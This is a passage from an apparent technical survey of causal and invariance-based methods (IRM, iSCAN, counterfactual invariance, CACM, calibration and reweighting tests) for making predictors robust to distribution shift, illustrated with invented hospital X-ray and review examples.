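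The same quantity, computed on the pooled data, reveals a shift. If L's mechanism is the same in all environments, so is its factor, and the second derivative stays constant. If the mechanism differs, the pooled distribution of L given its parents is a mixture of different bell curves, and the second derivative varies from point to point. iSCAN picks a leaf, checks it for a shift, and repeats this with the remaining variables. It can then estimate which arrows into the shifted variables have changed.

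The method does not require knowing which environment is the normal one, and it works however many arrows the graph has. But it assumes nonlinear functions, no hidden common causes, and additive noise that meets a condition, which Gaussian noise satisfies. Nonlinearity is essential because in a linear model with Gaussian noise, such as the example with two markers, the second derivative is constant for every variable, so the method would classify causes and effects alike as leaves.

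iSCAN would also leave part of the developer's question open. To work out whether a given predictor is stable to a shift in a certain variable, the developer needs to know how that variable is connected to the target and the features. A list of shifted variables alone does not contain this information.

Such a list would be especially useful to people who use IRM if it showed whether the target's own mechanism differs between the training environments, as it may have between Mount Sinai and NIH because of their labelling. If the mechanism does differ, the assumption IRM relies on is already false. IRM's training error might not reveal this, but a test for a shift in P(Y | parents of Y) could.

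### Images and other raw inputs

All of these methods need a table of meaningful variables. For images, an algorithm first has to find the variables. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose a method that does this in three steps:

1. A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an input into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them, learns the hidden variables behind the images.
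2. The method works out which of the hidden variables are direct causes of the target.
3. It trains a classifier on those causes alone.

An ordinary autoencoder would be unreliable for the first step, because many sets of hidden variables reconstruct the images equally well. Lu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by also giving the autoencoder the target and the environment label. They assume that, for a known target and environment, the hidden variables follow a distribution from a broad class called the exponential family, which lets them depend on one another. Under this and further conditions, they prove that the method recovers the hidden variables up to simple transformations and finds all the direct causes of the target. Because the representation no longer depends on the classifier, IRM's two-level problem becomes two simpler, separate problems. Their guarantee also covers nonlinear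 models, unlike the 2019 theorem.

The assumptions about the causal graph are demanding. The target must depend on its causes in the same way in every environment, no hidden variable may confound the relationships, and the process that turns the hidden variables into an image must be the same in all environments. This last condition fails if a new scanner produces a different image of the same lung in the same patient position, unless the scanner's properties are among the hidden variables.

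Like Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's factor U, the recovered variables have no names. The method might show that the seventh hidden variable depends on the environment, but someone would still have to find out whether it encodes orientation, colour or something nobody has a word for. A developer could compare images with high and low values of the variable and guess what it represents.

### Changes that look alike in the data

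Even with unlimited data from every training environment, two different shifts can be indistinguishable. Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, study this in a small linear model with a hidden common cause:

T = α × U + noise

Y = β × T + γ × U + noise

Suppose that T is a patient's dose of a drug, Y the outcome and U unrecorded frailty. There are two hospitals, the effect β is the same at both, and exactly one other part of the model has changed. It may be α, γ, the distribution of frailty, or the noise in the dose. (Kivva and colleagues set aside changes in the noise of Y.)

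They show that the data can reveal a change in γ or α. If γ changed, the doses have the same distribution at both hospitals but the outcomes do not. To detect a change in α, they compare two ratios. The first is the change in the average of T × Y divided by the change in the average of T², and the second is the change in the average of Y² divided by the change in the average of T × Y. The ratios differ if α changed and are equal if only frailty or the dose noise changed.

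But the data cannot show whether the distribution of frailty or the noise in the dose changed. To see why, let α, β and γ all be 1, so that T = U + noise and Y = T + U + noise. Since U equals T minus the noise in the dose, one can also write

Y = 2 × T − (noise in the dose) + noise

This model has the same form and produces the same recorded data, but the dose noise is now the hidden cause and frailty is the noise. The same change in the data is a change in the patients' frailty under one description, where the drug's effect is 1, and a change in how doctors vary the dose under the other, where the effect is 2. Kivva and colleagues prove that the data from the two hospitals do not determine the effect if both distributions change at once.

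These shifts are different for a developer, because a new prescribing guideline might cause one and an ageing population the other. The model is only a small special case, but it contains the same kind of hidden common cause that the intensive-care graph had in nine places. Kivva and colleagues also assume that only one thing changed, and it is hard to see how a developer could know that about two real hospitals.

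Detection methods can also report shifts in mechanisms that have not changed. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution*, examine data from populations in which some individuals leave more offspring than others. During the Industrial Revolution, for example, air pollution in Manchester favoured dark moths. If the conditions that favour certain traits differ between two populations, every trait involved in the selection becomes directly connected to the environment label, even if the mechanism that generates the trait within each individual is unchanged. Standard methods would list all of these traits as shifted. The independences in the data also cannot confirm that selection took place, because a graph without selection can always account for them equally well.

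The theorem concerns selection over generations, and Dai and colleagues note that one-off selection, such as who volunteers for a survey, is sometimes detectable. But one-off selection can cause a similar false alarm in hospital data. Suppose that 10% of the people exposed to a toxin near each of two hospitals develop a disease. One hospital records everyone exposed. The other admits all the exposed people with the disease but only half of those without it, so about 18% of its exposed patients have the disease. A test would indicate that the disease's mechanism had shifted, although only the admission policy differs. The alarm is still a useful warning, since a model trained at the first hospital would underestimate the risk at the second. But it would mislead a developer who tried to explain the difference or predict where it would occur next.

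### Shifts that have not happened yet

A list of discovered shifts covers only shifts that have already occurred among the training environments. In the example with two markers, the list would contain the equipment mechanism but not the orientation mechanism, even in the world where hospitals choose their own protocols.

Of the methods in this section, I-SPEC has the clearest way of handling shifts that the datasets don't contain, because the developer, not the algorithm, decides which mechanisms to protect against. Subbaswamy and Saria point out that with only one dataset, the developer has to rely on prior knowledge to make this decision. With several datasets, the developer can use the same knowledge to add to the shifts found in the data. A developer who saw that the hospital label had no arrow to orientation could ask radiologists whether protocols vary elsewhere and, if so, protect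 against shifts in orientation as well. The datasets would still supply most of the graph and some of the shifts.

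## The case for enforcing or testing chosen invariances without a full graph

If radiologists warn that imaging protocols may change, a developer has to make the predictor robust to the change, or at least test whether it is. Declarative methods do this with a causal graph, which is hard to draw for images and text. In a middle approach, the developer names a few attributes that should not affect the prediction, such as the orientation of an X-ray or the sentiment of a product review, and works out how each is related to the label. The rest of the process that produced the pixels or words can remain unknown.

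### Predictions that ignore a named attribute

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for an attribute Z not to matter. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z and everything that Z does not affect had stayed the same. For example, a model that predicts how many readers will find a review helpful should give the same prediction if the reviewer had disliked the shoes instead of liking them.

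A developer cannot check the definition directly, because nobody observes both versions of the same review, but can test one of its consequences with ordinary data. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect, and how this part relates to Z depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

In the X-ray case, the label causes the input, and the department links pneumonia to style. The part of the image that style does not affect is connected to style only through pneumonia. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it therefore contains no information about style, and an invariant predictor must satisfy

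f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

In the review case, the input causes the label, because readers decide whether a review is helpful after reading it. Suppose that book reviews tend to be more positive than clothing reviews, and that people who buy books are also quicker to vote a review helpful. Sentiment and helpfulness then have a common cause, the type of product. How much detail a review contains also affects its helpfulness, but detail and sentiment meet only at the label, so they are unrelated until someone takes the label into account. An invariant predictor must satisfy

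f(X) is independent of Z.

The condition also depends on why Y and Z are associated. The association can arise from selection, for example if the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and few horror films get that many unless they are excellent. If the input causes Y and only selection links Z to Y, the condition is again independence given Y.

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty that a developer can add to the ordinary training error. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for different values of Z, either over all examples or separately for each label. The developer needs a record of Z or a close proxy, such as a star rating for sentiment, but data from one environment are enough. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, independence is the fairness criterion known as demographic parity, and independence given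 Y is the one known as equalized odds.

### Why the wrong penalty does harm

Two invented examples show that the two conditions conflict. In both, the predictor does not use the attribute that should not matter. In the X-ray case, the predictor responds to a shadow that appears in 80% of images with pneumonia and 20% of those without, whatever the style. Of the patients with bedside X-rays, 70% have pneumonia, compared with 30% of the others. In the review case, the predictor responds to detail, which half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain. Readers find 90% of detailed positive reviews and 50% of brief positive reviews helpful, compared with 60% of detailed negative reviews and 20% of brief negative reviews.

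| | Share of all cases with a positive prediction | Share among cases with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside X-rays | 62% | 80% |
| Other X-rays | 38% | 80% |
| Positive reviews | 50% | 64% |
| Negative reviews | 50% | 75% |

The X-ray predictor satisfies the condition given the label but violates the overall one. A penalty on the difference between 62% and 38% would train the predictor to rely less on the shadow, the only feature it should use. The predictor could also reduce the difference by learning to recognize bedside X-rays and lower their scores, which would make it depend on style. The review predictor satisfies the overall condition but violates the one given the label, so a penalty on the difference between 64% and 75% would train it to rely less on detail.

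Experiments with BERT, a language model used here to classify text, support this. Veitch and colleagues trained it on Amazon clothing reviews, then measured how much its predictions changed when they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. When the task was to predict a product's category, which is a cause of the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty. In another test, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that these words carried information about an irrelevant attribute. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predicted labels under the matching penalty and 2.8% under the best version of the mismatched one.

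The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and the label changed. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the causal structure, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training data is also the best such predictor in every environment where only the spurious association differs and the label is equally common. This result specifies which shifts the predictor is protected against, which IRM does not do. The guarantee is narrow, because it excludes changes in how common the label is, such as a change in the prevalence of a disease.

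A predictor can satisfy the independence condition without being counterfactually invariant. The condition concerns whole distributions, so increases in some patients' scores can offset decreases in others'. The penalty can also remove useful information. Suppose a developer does not want the scores from a reward model, which rates a language model's answers during training, to depend on length. If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, a penalty that makes scores independent of length would also discourage the reward model from using accuracy. Veitch and colleagues name this kind of common cause, shared by the attribute and the part of the input it does not affect, as the main restriction on their method.

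### Several attributes at once

Real datasets may contain several irrelevant attributes, each related to the label in a different way. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) work out which conditions each type of relationship requires. They assume that hidden features cause the label and, together with the attributes, produce the image.

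| Relationship of the attribute to the label | What the representation must satisfy |
|---|---|
| None | Independent of the attribute, both overall and given the label |
| The label causes the attribute | Independent of the attribute given the label |
| A hidden common cause | Independent of the attribute overall |
| Selection | Independent of the attribute given the label |

"Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that no single independence condition is valid for every type of attribute. Any algorithm that always enforces the same condition must therefore fail on some dataset, and the paper includes IRM among these algorithms. Its alternative, CACM, requires the user to specify the type of each attribute and applies the corresponding penalty.

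On a version of Colored MNIST that also varied the rotation of the digits, CACM was 54.1% accurate in the new environment, compared with 39.6% for IRM and 25.2% for ERM. Kaur and colleagues also tested the methods on small NORB, a set of toy photographs, after making the lighting depend on the type of toy. CACM reached 85.4% and ERM 65.5%, while three penalties that used the wrong condition reached 72.7%, 76.2% and 79.7%. A wrong penalty was still better than none, but only with careful tuning, because accuracy fell below 40% as the weight on a wrong penalty grew. These figures are probably optimistic for deployment, because all the methods were tuned on validation data that resembled the test environment. CACM also used attribute information that the other methods lacked.

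The best of the three wrong conditions on small NORB was independence given the label, which the table above lists as correct for this type of attribute. It was wrong here because the environments contained different toys, so the features that cause the label varied with the environment and the condition held only within each environment. A developer must therefore know more than the type of each attribute, though still much less than a full graph.

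An analyst can test from data whether an attribute is associated with the label. But Kaur and colleagues find that when the causal features vary by environment, data cannot establish whether the association comes from causation, a common cause or selection, so someone who knows how the data arose has to specify which it is.

### Conditioning on the label instead of the prediction

IRM can also be changed by reversing what it holds fixed. It requires the average label to be the same in every environment for examples with the same features. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, instead require that

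E[f(X) | Y = y] is the same in all training environments, for every y.

Huh and Baidya call this principle MRI. Its practical version only requires the average of prediction × Y to be the same in every environment. IRMv1, with squared error, requires the average of prediction × Y to equal the average of prediction² within each environment. They argue that meeting IRMv1's requirement in every environment does not ensure that anything stays the same across environments, because the average of prediction² can differ between them.

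In the example from Kamath and colleagues, one feature, X₁, agrees with Y 90% of the time in both environments, while the other, X₂, agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂, with every variable coded as +1 or −1, the average of prediction × Y is 0.8a + 0.6b in the first environment and 0.8a + 0.5b in the second. These are equal only if b = 0, so the method finds the invariant rule that IRMv1 misses. Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear models, the practical version removes every unreliable feature if there are more training environments than unreliable features and the environments differ enough.

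The method assumes that Y has the same distribution in every environment, and it can fail badly when this is false. In the 2019 regression, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the noise variance s changes the spread of Y. For a prediction aX₁ + bX₂, the average of the prediction times Y is s(a + 2b), which is the same for every s only if a = −2b. The most accurate rule that meets this condition always predicts zero, so the method discards X₁, the reliable feature that IRM keeps. The hospitals that Zech and colleagues compared would also violate the assumption, because the pneumonia label was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH.

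### Editing the attribute in the training data

For some attributes, a developer can produce the counterfactual input directly instead of inferring what changing the attribute would do. If one department's X-rays in an archive have inverted colours, the developer can add an inverted copy of every image in the archive with the same label. The two colour schemes are then equally common among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it, so colour no longer predicts the disease. The developer can also penalize any difference between the predictions for an image and its copy.

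This technique, a form of data augmentation, does not require the developer to know whether the label causes the input. It also acts on individual examples, so changes in different patients' scores cannot cancel out. Veitch and colleagues count this as an advantage over their own penalties. For text, developers have swapped names, used generative models or paid people to rewrite passages.

The edit has to change the attribute and nothing else that matters. Inverting colours is easy, but no simple formula turns a back-to-front X-ray into the front-to-back one the same patient would have had. Swapping adjectives from a list doesn't remove sarcasm, so a model can learn to ignore the listed words and still respond to sentiment. Subbaswamy and colleagues point to image methods that combine augmentation with several views of the same object, which can also reduce dependence on style features that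 nobody has named.

### Calibration as evidence of invariance

After using any of these training methods, the developer still doesn't know how well it worked. To test a finished predictor, Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest building on a result from *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021). A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the patients who receive a score of 0.8 should have the disease.

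Suppose 85% of the patients a classifier scores at 0.9 are ill at one hospital, and 95% at another. The same score then means different things at the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on something that varies between them. Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if, for each score, the proportion of positive cases is the same in every environment. A classifier that is calibrated in every environment is therefore invariant. Conversely, a developer can calibrate an invariant classifier in every environment by replacing each score with the proportion of positive cases at that score. For example, if 70% of patients with a score of 0.9 are ill at every hospital, 0.9 becomes 0.7. Replacing the scores this way does not increase the squared error.

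If the representation is the prediction itself, calibration in every training environment is the same as IRM's original condition for the usual losses. But it is a stricter test than IRMv1, because it must hold at each score separately. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, IRMv1 chooses a rule that predicts an average label of 0.29 when the first feature is +1 and the second is −1. The true averages are 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, so the rule fails the calibration test.

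Wald and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, fine-tuning an ERM model with this penalty raised its accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. They proved their results only for linear models with unlimited data, and they present the theory as motivation rather than a full justification.

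Like IRM, this check covers only the ways the training hospitals differ. In the example with two markers, the analogous check for regression would not reveal that the prediction depends on the orientation rule.

### Reweighting the test data

To test a shift that the data do not contain, the developer can simulate it. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose choosing a mechanism, perhaps one that a discovery method has flagged, reweighting the evaluation data as if it had changed, and checking whether the predictor stays calibrated. The causal factorization supplies the weights. If only the mechanism of V changes, all the other factors cancel, and each patient's weight is

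new P(V | parents of V) / old P(V | parents of V)

The developer needs to know the parents of V, but not the rest of the graph.

Suppose half of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a marker appears on 80% of the X-rays of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the X-rays of those without. A predictor scores an X-ray 0.8 when the marker is present and 0.2 when it is absent. The developer wants to know how the predictor would behave at a hospital where technicians put the marker on half of the X-rays in each group.

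| X-rays | Number in the data | Weight | Number after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, pneumonia | 400 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 250 |
| Marker, no pneumonia | 100 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 250 |
| No marker, pneumonia | 100 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 250 |
| No marker, no pneumonia | 400 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 250 |

In the original data, 400 of the 500 patients with the marker have pneumonia, so the score of 0.8 is calibrated. After reweighting, the proportion is 250 out of 500, or 0.5, but the score is still 0.8, so the predictor is unstable to this shift. The test uses only the scores, the labels and the recorded marker, so it works just as well for a neural network whose features nobody can interpret.

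For a predictor that is calibrated in the original data, the general formula at a score v is

reweighted proportion of positives = v + Cov(weight, Y | score = v) / E[weight | score = v]

In the example, the covariance is −0.3 and the average weight is 1, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The predictor stays calibrated exactly when the weights are uncorrelated with the label among patients with the same score. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) studies predictors for which this covariance is zero for every function in a class of functions of the features and the label. It proves that, for suitable classes, such a predictor is invariant across a corresponding set of environments. A developer could therefore use the same calculation to test many shifts.

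A predictor that is stable to a change in the marker can still fail when prevalence changes. Suppose a predictor ignores the marker and gives 0.8 when it detects a shadow and 0.2 otherwise. The shadow appears in 80% of images with pneumonia and 20% of those without, and it is unrelated to the marker among patients with the same diagnosis. Reweighting for the marker leaves the proportion of patients with a shadow who have pneumonia at 0.8, so the predictor passes. But if pneumonia affects 20% of patients instead of 50%, the weights are 0.4 for patients with pneumonia and 1.6 for the others. The 400 patients with a shadow and pneumonia then count as 160, and the 100 with a shadow but no pneumonia also count as 160. The proportion falls to 0.5, and the predictor fails.

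A predictor can also pass a test without being useful. For example, one that scores every patient 0.5 stays calibrated however the marker is distributed, as long as half the patients have pneumonia.

Subbaswamy and colleagues used this kind of reweighting on real records, though they measured the change in the predictor's error rather than its calibration. The records covered 278,947 emergency department visits, 2.1% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors measured lactate in about one visit in nine, and more often when the patient had sepsis. The researchers modeled whether the measurement was missing, given sepsis, age and sex. They then replaced the model's estimate of the effect of sepsis with 100 other values and computed new weights for each, to simulate 100 ordering policies from one hospital's data.

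Reweighting can only make existing cases count for more or less. If no healthy patient's X-ray has the marker, no set of weights can show what the predictor would do with one. The problem is nearly as bad when such cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 healthy patients have the marker, simulating a hospital that marks half of its healthy patients gives each of those 10 a weight of 50, so the result depends heavily on their images.

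### Searching for the worst shift

A developer may not know which new value of a mechanism to test. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, search a whole family of shifts for the one that does the most damage. In their running example, doctors order a laboratory test depending on the patient's age and on whether the patient has the disease. The family is

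log-odds of a test = old log-odds + δ₀ for healthy patients, or + δ₁ for sick patients

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If δ₀ and δ₁ can take any value, the worst shift is to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is unrealistic. Thams and colleagues therefore limit the distance of (δ₀, δ₁) from zero, which a mark on a causal graph cannot express.

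Finding the worst shift by reweighting is difficult, because the error can have many local peaks and large weights make the estimates unreliable. Thams and colleagues approximate the error near the training distribution with a quadratic function of δ:

error(δ) ≈ error(0) + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

The term g contains the first derivatives of the error at δ = 0, and H contains the second derivatives. The developer can estimate both from the training distribution without computing weights. With these estimates, an efficient algorithm can find the maximum of the quadratic within the allowed distance. For a uniform change in testing, g is the average covariance between the error and test orders among patients of the same age and disease status. If the model makes more errors on tested patients than on untested ones within these groups, a small increase in testing raises the overall error.

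The marker example can be checked by hand. Diagnosing pneumonia whenever the marker is present is 80% accurate. Moving the marker's frequency from 80% in one group and 20% in the other to 50% in both changes each log-odds by about 1.39, which is a distance of 1.96. If the developer allows a distance of 2, the worst shift is slightly larger than this one and reduces accuracy to about 49%. The quadratic approximation gives 48%, but at a distance of 8 it gives a negative accuracy, so it is useful only for fairly small shifts.

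Thams and colleagues tried the method on a network that classified faces as male or female. They generated synthetic images with attributes such as baldness and lipstick, and allowed 31 probabilities to change. The worst shift they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, averaged over 100 simulations. In a typical case, it raised the proportion of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9% and lowered the proportion of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. A search based on reweighting found a less harmful shift. It estimated that accuracy would fall to 82.1%, but the actual figure was 88.9%. This supports the concern about large weights, since the search selected shifts whose damage reweighting overestimated.

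The causal structure still matters for choosing the family. If a developer models test orders as depending on disease but leaves out age, the weights will also change the distribution of patients' ages, which no real testing policy could do. The method covers only recorded attributes, so it can simulate a change in how often sick patients have bedside X-rays, but not a new scanner that alters the image while every recorded attribute stays the same. Thams and colleagues warn that if the family leaves out an important change, the estimated worst-case error will be too low and give false confidence.

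### Testing without a named attribute

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to name an attribute. It assumes that Y is a function of its causes plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The function's average squared error is then the same for patients with high predictions as for patients with low ones. The method creates synthetic environments by reweighting a single dataset according to the predictor's output, then penalizes differences in error between these environments or tests for them.

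The weights used to create the synthetic environments depend only on the features, so P(Y | X) never changes. These environments can represent a hospital with more high-risk patients, but not one where technicians place the marker differently for the same diagnosis. Simulating that difference requires weights that also depend on the label.

A predictor can also satisfy the criterion while using an unreliable feature. In the example with two markers, if all the noise is Gaussian, ordinary regression on data from one hospital uses the cause, the orientation marker and the equipment marker. Its errors are independent of its predictions, so it satisfies the criterion. Yang and colleagues need an additional assumption to single out the causal predictor. When they have data from several real environments, they combine their penalty with one that compares those environments. On data from experiments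 that switched off genes in human cells, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

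## Whether diverse training environments can replace a list of shifts

Causal graphs, discovery methods and penalties on named attributes all require someone to decide which changes matter. A defender of IRM can argue that sufficiently diverse training environments make this decision unnecessary. Training would then discard every effect of Y, including effects nobody had thought of, and the predictor would be reliable wherever Y keeps the same relationship to its causes. The 2019 theorem supports this argument for linear models, though it requires many environments. Later work specifies more precisely how much diversity is needed, and what kind.

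### Counting environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse IRM in a simple model of classification:

Y = 1 with a fixed probability, and −1 otherwise

Z₁ = Y × μ₁ + noise

Z₂ = Y × μ₂ + noise

X = f(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ contains the invariant features, whose averages μ₁ and noise are the same in every environment. Z₂ contains the environmental features, whose averages μ₂ and noise variance depend on the environment. The learner has unlimited data from each training environment but receives only X, from which it could in principle recover both Z₁ and Z₂. The optimal invariant predictor predicts as well as possible from Z₁ and ignores Z₂.

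Suppose f is linear. If there are more training environments than environmental features, every useful linear representation that meets IRM's condition ignores Z₂, apart from degenerate cases. If there are at least as many environmental features as environments, and the averages are linearly independent, some representation meets the condition, uses Z₂ and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor, so IRM's objective favors the wrong predictor.

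An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose one invariant feature averages 0.8 in sick patients and −0.8 in healthy ones. Two markers on the image also depend on the disease. In sick patients, the first marker averages 1 and the second 0.5 at hospital A, and the reverse at hospital B. Healthy patients' averages have the opposite sign. All the noise has variance 1, and half the patients are sick. Each marker's average differs between hospitals, but the sum of the two markers averages 1.5 in sick patients at both. The best estimate of the log-odds from the sum is 1.5 times the sum at both hospitals, so the sum passes IRM's test.

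| Predictor | Accuracy at A and B | Accuracy where both markers are reversed from A |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature alone | 79% | 79% |
| Sum of the markers alone | 86% | 14% |
| Invariant feature and sum | 91% | 36% |

IRM chooses the last predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that a predictor using only environmental features can meet the condition and beat the optimal invariant predictor in training if those features are informative enough, as the second row illustrates.

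A third hospital where both markers average 1 in sick patients would solve the problem, because the best log-odds from the sum there are 2 × sum. But even a hundred more hospitals would not help if the two averages added up to 1.5 in each, as they do when both are 0.75. This could happen if technicians tag the sickest patients' X-rays with one of two tokens and hospitals differ only in which token they prefer, since the total would then stay about the same everywhere.

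The requirement is milder than the 2019 theorem's, but Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that it is necessary in their model. The earlier work contains no such proof. They expect images to have far more environmental features than any dataset has environments. With 1,000 such features, a developer would need data from at least 1,001 hospitals.

### Nonlinear inputs and predictors that are almost invariant

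For nonlinear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls, but both the invariant and environmental features outside them, where the classifier uses the environmental features as ERM would.

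Hardly any training example falls outside the balls. With 1,000 environmental features and balls about 22% wider than an example's typical distance from its average, the constructed predictor differs from the optimal invariant one on fewer than one training example in 30 trillion, so IRM's penalty is tiny. But in an environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every example falls outside the balls. If the markers' relationship to the label is also strongly reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

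The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorize them. The predictor's existence is still a serious problem for a guarantee, because a developer who sees a penalty near zero cannot rule it out. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that training environments covering all possible environments would prevent the failure, but that ERM should then do just as well.

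Kamath and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by restricting how environments can vary. They describe each environment by a parameter θ and assume the probability of every outcome is an analytic function of θ. The values of such a function on any short interval determine it everywhere, as with a polynomial. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two training environments then have the same invariant predictors as the whole family of environments. For IRMv1's weaker condition, the proof needs the training values of θ to fill a region.

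Without this smoothness, even infinitely many environments can be too few. Kamath and colleagues prove that there is a family of environments whose probabilities change continuously with θ, yet training on every θ between 0 and 0.25 does not identify the invariant predictors for θ up to 1. Hospitals could easily behave this way. For example, θ could be the share of patients too ill to move, and hospitals might begin to change their imaging protocol only when θ exceeds 0.25. The orientation of the image would then have the same relationship to the disease in every hospital with a lower θ, however many of them supplied data.

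The phrase "almost any" also relies on an assumption. It means that exceptions have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random from a continuous range. The 2019 theorem and the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues are qualified in the same way. But hospitals follow shared guidelines and buy from the same few manufacturers, so several can have exactly the same protocol. The orientation marker is one of these supposedly negligible exceptions, because its mechanism was identical at all three training hospitals.

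The hopeful result concerns predictors that are exactly invariant, while the predictor in the construction with the balls is only almost invariant, so the two are compatible. Requiring exact invariance does not work on real data. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which one feature disagrees with Y 25% of the time in all three and another disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time respectively. Enforcing IRMv1's condition exactly gives the invariant rule. They then changed each figure by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error might, and the same procedure returned the rule that always predicts zero. A developer therefore has to allow small violations, which also lets in predictors that are almost invariant in training but fail elsewhere.

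### Enough diversity and still the wrong predictor

IRM can select a poor predictor even when the training environments are diverse enough. In the example where IRMv1 did worse than ERM, Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different training environments already rule out every predictor that is not invariant across the whole family. Only the invariant rule and the predictor that always outputs zero meet IRM's full condition. Other predictors satisfy IRMv1's weaker condition in every environment, so adding environments never rules them out. Training selects the invariant rule only if the unreliable feature disagrees with Y between about 29% and 71% of the time on average. At an average of 50%, ERM would ignore that feature too.

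A second example concerns the full objective. Suppose two laboratory tests each give −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means inconclusive, and Y is again −1 or 1. Given either test alone, the average of Y is 0.3 times the result at every hospital. Given both tests, it varies, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. The first test is inconclusive for a third of patients everywhere. The second is inconclusive for a share of 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the hospital and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. Kamath and colleagues calculate the losses, defined as half the mean squared error:

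loss with the first test = 0.47

loss with the second test = 0.47 + 0.09 × θ

If θ is negative at all the training hospitals, IRM selects the second test. At a hospital where θ is close to 1/3, that test is almost always inconclusive and its loss approaches 0.5, the same as always predicting zero. The first test has the lower worst-case risk. The difference in risk is small, and the example lets Y's dependence on the two tests together change, which the 2019 promise excludes. But although the training data identify all the invariant predictors here, choosing between them still requires knowing how often the second test will be inconclusive elsewhere.

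### Two separate requirements

Patel splits "diverse enough" into two requirements. Both apply to sets of recorded variables, and Patel assumes throughout that no environment changes the mechanism of Y.

Descendant activation requires that, for every set of variables containing an effect of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments. This normally holds if, for each effect, some environment changes a mechanism on a causal path from Y to that effect. The orientation marker violates descendant activation.

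Parent activation requires the same of every set that omits one of Y's parents. Some environment must shift the distribution of each parent given the others, and the shift must remain visible in Y when that parent is left out. The shift can be hidden if the parents' effect saturates. For example, if a high dose of one toxin causes the maximum damage, data from a hospital where everyone has had that dose cannot show the effect of a second toxin.

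If both requirements hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all of Y's parents and none of its descendants. The parents are the smallest such set, so the intersection that ICP returns is the full set of parents. If either requirement fails, other sets can also be invariant.

IRM's safety depends mainly on descendant activation. When only parent activation fails, some sets that lack a parent pass, but IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest error, and adding the missing parents cannot raise that error. ICP would merely report fewer causes. In Patel's simulations, the overlap between the reported and true parents fell from 0.41 to 0.03 (where 1 is perfect) when parent activation failed, because the procedure reported almost nothing. When descendant activation fails, selecting for low error can lead IRM to include effects, because the effects that pass often improve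 the prediction.

Representation learning makes the requirement stricter. In the example with hospitals A and B, both markers vary, and every set of variables that contains a marker fails the test, so a search over sets would keep only the invariant feature. But IRM can also form the sum of the markers, which passes. The effects must therefore have varied in enough different combinations, as well as individually.

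Even environments that meet the requirements may not help. Patel simulated five environments with 1,000 candidate variables, four of them parents of Y, and disturbed every effect of Y so that descendant activation held by design. A linear version of IRMv1 selected four variables at each of four sample sizes, and none of them were parents. Linear ICP found half of the parents at the largest sample size and selected no wrong variables. The true relationships were nonlinear, which put both methods at a disadvantage, and the results are averages over only eight runs.

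Large differences between diverse environments reveal unstable relationships, but they also make invariance harder to test and can lead a test to reject stable relationships. This helps explain why two of Patel's tests rejected the true parents at rates of 0.493 and 1.000 instead of 0.05. One test compares cases with similar predicted values instead of similar features, so a difference in the features can look like a change in the mechanism of Y. The other has to estimate which environment a case came from, and strong interventions make this almost certain from the features alone.

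### Measuring diversity

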